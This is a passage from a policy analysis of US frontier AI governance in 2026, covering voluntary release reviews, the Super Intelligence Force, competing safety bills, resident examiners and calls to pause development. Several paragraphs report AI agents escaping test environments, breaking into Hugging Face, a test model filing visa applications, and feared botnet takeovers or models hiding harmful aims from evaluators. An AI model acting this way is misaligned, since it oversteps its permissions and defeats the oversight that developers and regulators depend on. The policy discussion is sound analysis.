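On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners, as officials had asked. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI described it as a short-term step while it worked with officials on the order's framework and on a repeatable process for future releases. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and the Center for American Progress quotes that passage as evidence of government approval.

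OpenAI mentioned no legal authority in its account of the request. There was no letter threatening penalties, so OpenAI had nothing to appeal and customers had no obvious order to challenge. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and was not among the partners had to wait.

The request also went beyond the executive order, which provides for a review before trusted partners receive a model. OpenAI had already given the model to those partners. Officials were influencing its later release to the public, for which the order has no procedure or time limit.

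The delay was short, and there may have been good reasons for it. A limited release gives defenders a head start on attackers, which was also Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos at first. But nobody has published the criteria for choosing OpenAI's partners, or the finding that made a broad launch acceptable in July when it had not been in June.

### Whether this is licensing under another name

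Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these events add up to a licensing system. No single step created it, he says, but the government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. Congress did not explicitly authorise any of this. Conner worries that a president could secretly abuse such a system. In his hypothetical examples, the government treats one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the other's, or makes a rival to a company in which the president's family has invested wait indefinitely for approval. The examples are persuasive because an outsider would have no published standard by which to show that either decision was improper.

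The Brennan Center asks who has the final say if the 30 days run out and officials still object. Formally the developer does, but it knows that going ahead could bring legal and financial trouble. When the centre wrote this on 16 June, the industry already had the example of the Anthropic controls. Before those, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use. The centre also doubts that the government is equipped for the job. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, which weakens the claim that the executive should decide because it knows best.

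Just Security's analysis, written before the export controls, describes large developers as willing partners in the arrangement who might cooperate without any threat. A review run through personal contacts suits companies that have those contacts, and a small group of "trusted partners" with early access to the best models would gain an advantage over everyone else. The result could be as bad for a small competitor as compulsory licensing, and harder to challenge.

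Defenders of the administration can reply that the review is not a licensing system, because no law makes it illegal to release a frontier model without review. The wait for GPT-5.6 was about two weeks, less than the order's 30 days. The action against Anthropic followed a specific warning about a security flaw. The published accounts don't show that Anthropic had refused a review, so the case is weak evidence that officials punish companies for refusing one. The break-ins by AI models later that summer also showed that the danger is real. Conner himself accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

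The defenders are right on the narrow legal question, but their answer leaves developers and customers in an odd position, because a real licensing system would give them protections they now lack. A company that seeks approval for a drug can read the standard it has to meet. If the Food and Drug Administration refuses, the company gets written reasons and can have a hearing and then appeal to a court. Such protections are possible even when the government requires secrecy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from publishing a patent application that would endanger national security, but the inventor may appeal and claim compensation.

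### Whether a voluntary review can stay voluntary

A company can be legally free to refuse the government and still have no sensible way to do so. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually followed up with a visit. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship even though the distributor had been formally free to ignore the lists. Courts have not settled how far releasing an AI model counts as speech, so a developer could not rely on the same result, but the Court's reasoning about pressure still applies.

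A rough calculation shows why developers would give way. De Mooy counts two weeks of restricted release for GPT-5.6 and nineteen days of shutdown for Anthropic's models. If a developer cares only about lost days, and each day hurts it equally in either case, it should agree to wait whenever it thinks the chance of a shutdown otherwise is above 14 in 19, or about 74%. But switching off a model that customers depend on probably hurts a developer more than delaying one they have never used. If each day of shutdown is twice as harmful, the threshold falls to about 37%. It may be lower still, since OpenAI could serve its partners during the wait, and Anthropic had no assurance that its shutdown would end after nineteen days.

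The June controls can therefore affect what companies do without the government threatening anyone again. Even if officials sincerely describe a request as voluntary, the company receiving it will remember what happened to Anthropic, whether or not that action was entirely justified.

Pressure can also come from outside the government. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned its clients that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards once most of an industry has joined. A company that stayed out might then have to explain to customers, or to a court after an accident, why it had skipped a review that its competitors accepted. Many safety practices have spread this way, and such pressure is not sinister in itself, but it is harder to defend when the standard is secret, because a company cannot show that it met the same requirements by other means.

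The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review, released its model and suffered no retaliation. No such case is publicly known, though one could exist, since companies need not disclose whether they took part. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that the government's knowledge will have gaps if major developers do decline. For the scheme to be both lawful and useful, companies must feel free to decline but still be worried enough about the consequences to take part.

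### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October the administration has begun to build a more permanent structure. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its responsibilities include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*), where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI.

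The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on the White House Accord, while Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The report's scope is wider than that of the executive order, whose benchmark measures only cyber capabilities.

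The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". But the meeting on 15 October did not discuss new laws or rules, so the warning came without a new penalty. A company that reported late would have to guess which existing power the government might use.

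The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force under a memorandum of 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force organises the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI, prevents conflicts between investigations, recommends priorities and drafts guidance on judging companies' compliance measures. On request, prosecutors are to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. This coordination is sensible when several offices might pursue the same company. It also brings the officials who ask developers for cooperation closer to those who can prosecute them, and a developer may well consider that when deciding whether to refuse a request.

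Reuters' summary of the Force's meeting with the Accord's signatories on 3 December did not mention publication of the testing framework. Congress may be the next to demand it. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. A congressional committee can subpoena documents that a nonprofit failed to get.

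## The case for binding standards checked by outside examiners

Subpoenas could show how officials reached their decisions in June, but they would not give the next developer a rule to follow. Supporters of legislation want Congress to write that rule and have outside examiners check compliance.

Their argument starts with conflict of interest. "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause," James Madison wrote in 1787, because his interest would bias his judgment. A developer loses money every week it holds back a finished model, so even honest staff have a reason to read an ambiguous test result as reassuring. Outsiders can do little to correct them because, according to Brundage (2026), they lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

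Presidents and their officials have interests too, and supporters of legislation think a statute would restrain them better than current arrangements do. Anyone can read a statute, and it applies to every company that meets its criteria. If Congress leaves the details to an agency, the agency normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. Congress exempted export controls from most of this procedure, which is partly why Anthropic had poor options in June.

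The executive would still have a role under legislation. Most of the bills now before Congress would give their main powers to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. A commerce secretary who disliked the law could write weak standards or neglect to enforce them. Developers can also lobby Congress as easily as the White House, so a public rule may still be bad.

### What the proposals would require

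In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first of the current proposals, a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state rules for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced with other members in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act's requirements depend on the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

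Trahan has since revised the bill, and other lawmakers have proposed two stronger ones. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

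Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles instead of a bill. Two, enforceable federal standards and continuous testing, directly concern frontier models. The others cover disclosure and consequences, public-private partnerships, protections for children and workers, and international cooperation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for specialised standards for open-source models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned paper from November, is closer to a plan for national security oversight.

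Other bills concentrate on one power. The American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes, would make National Security Agency review compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out its terms. In early December 2026 the proposals compare as follows, with the FRONTIER Act in its revised form:

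| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who examines, and when | Power to stop a model, and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's principles | NIST, with other agencies | Independent auditors before release; government and independent experts continually | No release until an audit confirms compliance; "consequences" for failures |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard; large developers keep risk frameworks | Independent verification organisations, repeatedly | Government may block a dangerous model |
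| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Independent verification organisations, before release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal use or release | Commerce secretary may block release; developer liable for its models' unintended actions against third parties |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with the Defense Department and the NSA | NSA, for 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations |
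| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | Company reports incidents to DHS within 15 days | DHS may order a slowdown or shutdown; fines up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | NIST, national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies | Federal examiners inside the company, while it builds the model | No power to halt stated; civil liability and penalties for concealing serious risks |

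The difference over standards matters most. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would have no federal safety standard to apply, so the audit would depend largely on what the developer had written in its own framework. The Accord has the same weakness, but the act would still improve on it because the audit would be a legal duty and the government could step in afterwards. Cantwell and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want the government to define what is safe enough, which is more useful but depends on someone being able to write such a standard.

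Timing matters almost as much, because a review before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. The SAFE AI Act would cover models before a company uses them internally. The Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack, covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. As described, the law might not cover a new model for months, however dangerous the model was.

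A shutdown power may also add less than it appears to. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant. This seems largely right for closed models, since Anthropic switched off two models within days when the government gave it reason to. The new elements in Lieu's bill are an official's power to order a shutdown and the fine for ignoring that order.

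Under the American AI Security Act, a company may release its model if the NSA doesn't finish its review in time, a protection developers lacked in June. Officials could therefore no longer delay a release indefinitely, but if the agency had too few staff, models would be released before their reviews were finished.

### How resident examination works

A resident examiner works for the regulator but has a desk at the regulated company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of resident examiners at the largest of these banks. Federal law entitles them to examine all of a bank's affairs, so they can read internal reports and question staff without waiting for an annual audit. When they find a problem, they write to the bank's managers and directors and expect them to correct it. If the bank refuses, officials elsewhere in the agency decide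 whether to begin formal proceedings for an order to stop the practice. The bank gets a hearing and can appeal to a federal court.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. They walk through the plant, watch maintenance and read the operators' logs, and the commission publishes most of its inspection reports. Bank examination reports, by contrast, are confidential by law, because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. An AI regulator would need to combine these approaches. It would need to withhold working methods for getting past a model's safeguards, but it could report that a developer had failed to fix a weakness in them.

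*A Safety and Security Framework* combines these two approaches with a third from the Pentagon, which stations staff from its Defense Contract Management Agency inside weapons factories. Its examiners would have full access to facilities and models, to test whether the safeguards fit the model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. This limit is meant to address the fear that an official with power over a release could use it to influence a model's political answers, but developers would need a way to complain if examiners exceeded it.

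A resident examiner at a frontier developer could read test records while the tests were running. A resident at Anthropic might have found Claude's break-ins sooner, or asked beforehand whether the test environment was really cut off from the internet. Nobody can be sure, since the company's own engineers had the same opportunity. But the resident would have had no launch date to meet and would have had to report the break-ins to the government.

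In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Resident bank examiners also work inside the companies they check, but the law gives them access, whereas an embedded evaluator needs the developer's consent. The developer and evaluator therefore need a contract that settles who pays, which models and records the evaluator sees, and whether it can publish a finding the company dislikes. The evaluator could stop a release only if the developer had agreed in advance to obey it. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Evelyn Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

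Similar terms applied earlier, when METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR unusually good access, including to the model's written reasoning. But because METR had seen confidential information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, which helps, and there is no sign that OpenAI used it to hide a danger. Still, readers could not know what the report would have contained without it.

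Unlike the bills, the pledges let evaluators start work without waiting for Congress. The pledges may also show what access is practical and which findings a company can safely disclose. A legislature could later make the better terms compulsory for developers that have pledged nothing.

### Examiners who depend on the companies

An evaluator can be independent even if the developer pays it, provided the developer cannot choose or replace it. Banks and nuclear plants pay most of the cost of their own regulators through compulsory fees, but a bank cannot choose its examiner or replace one who is too strict.

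The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories had to have pollution audits, and normally hired and paid the auditors themselves. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, and smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Still, an ordinary commercial relationship had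 badly corrupted the audits, and cheap changes to how auditors were chosen, paid and checked made them much more accurate.

This evidence bears on a bill Anthropic has been circulating. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The ban on outcome-based fees is sensible but incomplete, because if developers also choose their evaluators, an evaluator that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

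Government examiners can also become too close to a company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the commission's staff suspected dangerous cracks there and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the commission let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

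Regulators have some defences against this. The nuclear commission moves resident inspectors to another site after several years and forbids them to own shares in the companies they oversee. An AI regulator could copy both rules, and would probably also need a waiting period before an examiner could take a job with a developer. The waiting period would make recruitment harder, because many of the best candidates would be people who hope to work at a frontier company one day.

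There may also be too few qualified examiners. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. His alternative depends on federal agencies that also struggle to hire. The top ordinary federal salary is just under $200,000 a year, far below what a frontier developer pays a good researcher.

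Fairly few examiners would be needed. The comptroller's office had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, and teams of that size at six developers would come to about 390 people. Congress could exempt them from the normal pay scale, as it has done for bank regulators, and charge the developers for the cost. Even a team of that size can miss serious risks, though. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on derivatives trades whose danger the examiners had failed to recognise in time.

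### Constitutional limits on approval and inspection

A law that required government approval before release would face a First Amendment challenge, because courts are very suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that a state board approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wants to forbid a film, and carry the burden of proof there.

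Courts might allow more regulation of a frontier model than of a film. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that computer code can be speech, but said the order was aimed at what the program did. A test of whether a model can break into a power station is also aimed at what the model can do, and would be much easier to defend than a test of whether its answers are misleading or offensive. A law limited to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would therefore have better prospects in court.

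The legal risk differs by bill. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, which is close to what *Freedman* requires. Gottheimer's bill sets a firm time limit. The MONITOR Act is the most at risk because nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Whether judges upheld it might depend on how precise its criteria were and how quickly a developer who was refused approval could get to court.

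Resident examiners raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court allows routine inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. AI development has no comparable history of regulation. Congress could deal with this by having judges issue inspection warrants, which require less evidence than criminal warrants, or by giving companies a chance to contest a demand before they comply. Either method would slow examiners down a little without making their job impossible.

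### Developers that ask for rules

Some developers say they want binding rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which cited growing dangers in hacking, biology and autonomy and proposed a federal framework. On 9 September, according to Reuters, the company pressed for mandatory national safety rules. Its sequel to the June paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urged governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. In a letter to California's governor on 20 October, the company backed "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

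One can take these requests at face value. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could escape a test environment and attack another company. A developer that wants to spend longer on safety also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so it has good reason to want a law that slows both. That motive is self-interested but compatible with sincere worry about the risk.

The proposals give only limited support to a more suspicious reading, that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, so a start-up would be exempt.

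More plausibly, the companies want protection from stricter regulation. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's blueprint appeared in the same week as the Great American AI Act draft and Altman's meetings with congressional leaders. Federal rules already looked possible, and a company that expects a law has a strong reason to help write it.

Anthropic's bill contains similar signs. According to CNA, the government could block a model only if it could foresee imminent harm exceeding $1 billion in damage or 50 people dead or badly hurt. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. None of the incidents disclosed so far has done harm on that scale, though the test concerns future risk. Only Commerce could seek a suspension, and only a federal judge could order one.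 The bill would also override some state laws. These terms are very attractive to a company that Commerce had shut down by letter for nearly three weeks.

They are also much of what independent critics of the June controls had asked for, including a written standard, a single responsible agency and a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That seems a fair way to judge it, since nobody can settle what Anthropic's executives want. Readers can compare the company's $1 billion threshold with the other bills and ask why the government should have to wait for a danger that large.

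### What could pass in 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so an AI bill supported by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and favours strong regulation, thinks this is probably achievable, since several Republican senators have pushed for action on AI.

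The veto is a bigger obstacle. National Law Review notes that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, normally 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin doubts they could find that many without weakening the rules so much that they would be of little use.

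Congress could instead attach AI provisions to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill or the laws that fund the government. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left in place a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits, but Congress overrode him within days. A must-pass bill suits a modest measure better than a complete regulatory system, because a fight over the AI provisions can delay everything else in the bill. Wiblin suggests using one to fund the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. That would begin to ease the shortage of examiners before Congress had decided what they should enforce.

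Democrats also disagree among themselves. Their proposals range from standards written by NIST to federal charters for AI companies, like those banks hold. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, so the bill may lose its most important Republican. Maloy, a Republican, supports the SAFE AI Act, and Republicans have also joined a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members.

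Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January, but it was still in committee in late November. If it doesn't pass in time, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Lieu will have more influence because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts pressure for frontier safety legislation but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, is more hopeful. She told AP that public interest and the spread of state laws had created "real dealmaking potential".

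Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in July 2027 and managed to get it past the president, the delayed measures would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends.

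## The case for slowing or stopping development first

People who believe that developers are already losing control of their models think January 2029 is far too late. They argue that every other guardrail depends on someone being able to control the model. A trained refusal helps only if the training holds in situations nobody has tested, and a shutdown order helps only if somebody can still carry it out. They therefore want the first guardrail to be a limit on building any system that a company hasn't shown it can control.

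Advocates of slowing or stopping development first cite the break-ins of 2026 as their main evidence, and outside examiners might not have prevented those break-ins. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who says that testers can see whether a model behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Wiblin fears that companies will build superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people) that have harmful aims and can hide them. An honest examiner could approve such a system without detecting the danger.

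Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants AI development to stop, says that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others put it above 90%. He argues that nobody would keep a bridge open while its engineers debated whether those were the odds of it collapsing.

One reply is that control is a matter of degree. The break-ins did little damage, and the companies regained control of their agents. Another is that nobody can demonstrate control over a system that doesn't exist yet. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause some researchers requested in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He considers today's models good enough to learn from, so he wants more time now. But researchers could also study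 today's models during a complete halt, so his argument doesn't settle how much to slow development.

### Four different demands

People who share this worry are asking for different things. The mildest request came on 28 July 2026 in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,224 by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

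OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but only a small minority of staff signed. Mowshowitz reproduces one count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Soares complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's break-ins or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because it let people with different fears sign.

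Amodei went further on 12 September. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast is a well-informed guess. His plan has three steps: evaluators working inside each company, limits on progress that companies in democracies agree among themselves, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he wants an antitrust waiver for the companies and proposes four levels of coordination with China, the most ambitious of which is a full pause.

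In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed that legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

In the week of 30 November, the campaign group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to stop all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. The group had already organised a walkout on 20 October. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United and Public Citizen among the partners.

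The group's model is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* attributes the movement's success to a simple demand that applied to both sides, and notes that an estimated one million people marched in New York in June 1982. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's судgement that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Neither government adopted the freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and historians still argue about how much the protests contributed. Aroneanu's reason for a pause concerns only Congress, so it omits the promise from the other side that Forsberg thought essential.

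Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for one. Their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means losing the legal right to exist.

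The proposals differ most in how the restraint would start and end:

| Demand | What starts it | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Unspecified; the signatories want the option | Depends on tools nobody has built yet | Unspecified |
| Amodei's slower pace | Recent events, which he thinks already justify it | Evaluators inside the companies; checks abroad unresolved | No fixed end; companies take "adequate time" on safety and evaluators confirm it |
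| Irreplaceable's freeze | Immediate | Unspecified in the slogan | Apparently, new legislation |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Passage of the bill | New federal agency | The agency has rules and a review process |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Passage of the bill | The same agency | Nothing; it is permanent |

The ban has the clearest legal form, but its definition of superintelligence is ambiguous. According to its summary, it covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The summary doesn't say whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Current frontier models already outperform most people at mathematics, programming and many kinds of written work, so a prosecutor could argue that some products on sale are superintelligent. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders'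 office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher bar.

Earlier proposals were more exact about when to stop and restart. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggested that a developer should pause certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, from a voluntary one relying on public pressure to a legal requirement. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It had over 50,000 signatures when *AISN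 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* reported on it. These conditions are vague too, but unlike a permanent ban, they set out what developers would have to show.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

The letter's signatories said that competition prevents any one company from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard idea from game theory. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profit and danger.

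| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Racing gets A 10 points instead of 8 if B slows, and 4 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, although both would prefer the 8 they could have had by slowing together. A promise to slow doesn't help, since each company gains by breaking it. A 4-point penalty for racing would help, because racing would then bring 6 against a rival that slows and 0 against one that races, which is less than slowing brings in either case.

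Now suppose the companies are more frightened, so that racing alone is worth 7 instead of 10. Each would now slow if it were certain the other would too. But if A thinks the probability that B will slow is *p*, slowing is worth 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing is better only when *p* is above 75%. A company can therefore want a general slowdown and still race because it is only 60% sure that its rival will slow. Evaluators who can confirm that the rival has slowed may then be enough to stop the race, without any penalty for racing.

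Real companies have more choices than this, and several paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for rivals. Companies can evidently manage a pause of a few weeks, but that doesn't mean they could manage a year. Elon Musk expects research to continue but thinks companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but not break-ins during testing.

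A government can use the law to change the incentives of companies in its own country. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace development, with almost no preparation. If so, the letter's signatories are too pessimistic about domestic tools, and the missing tools are mainly international.

The New Indian Express describes a model of an AI race between countries by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that Amodei, who wants tighter chip controls on China, should give more attention to sharing evidence of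 danger with Beijing.

### The objections

The most obvious drawback of a slowdown is losing the good that AI would have done in the meantime. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, so a sudden halt could also hurt people who don't use it.

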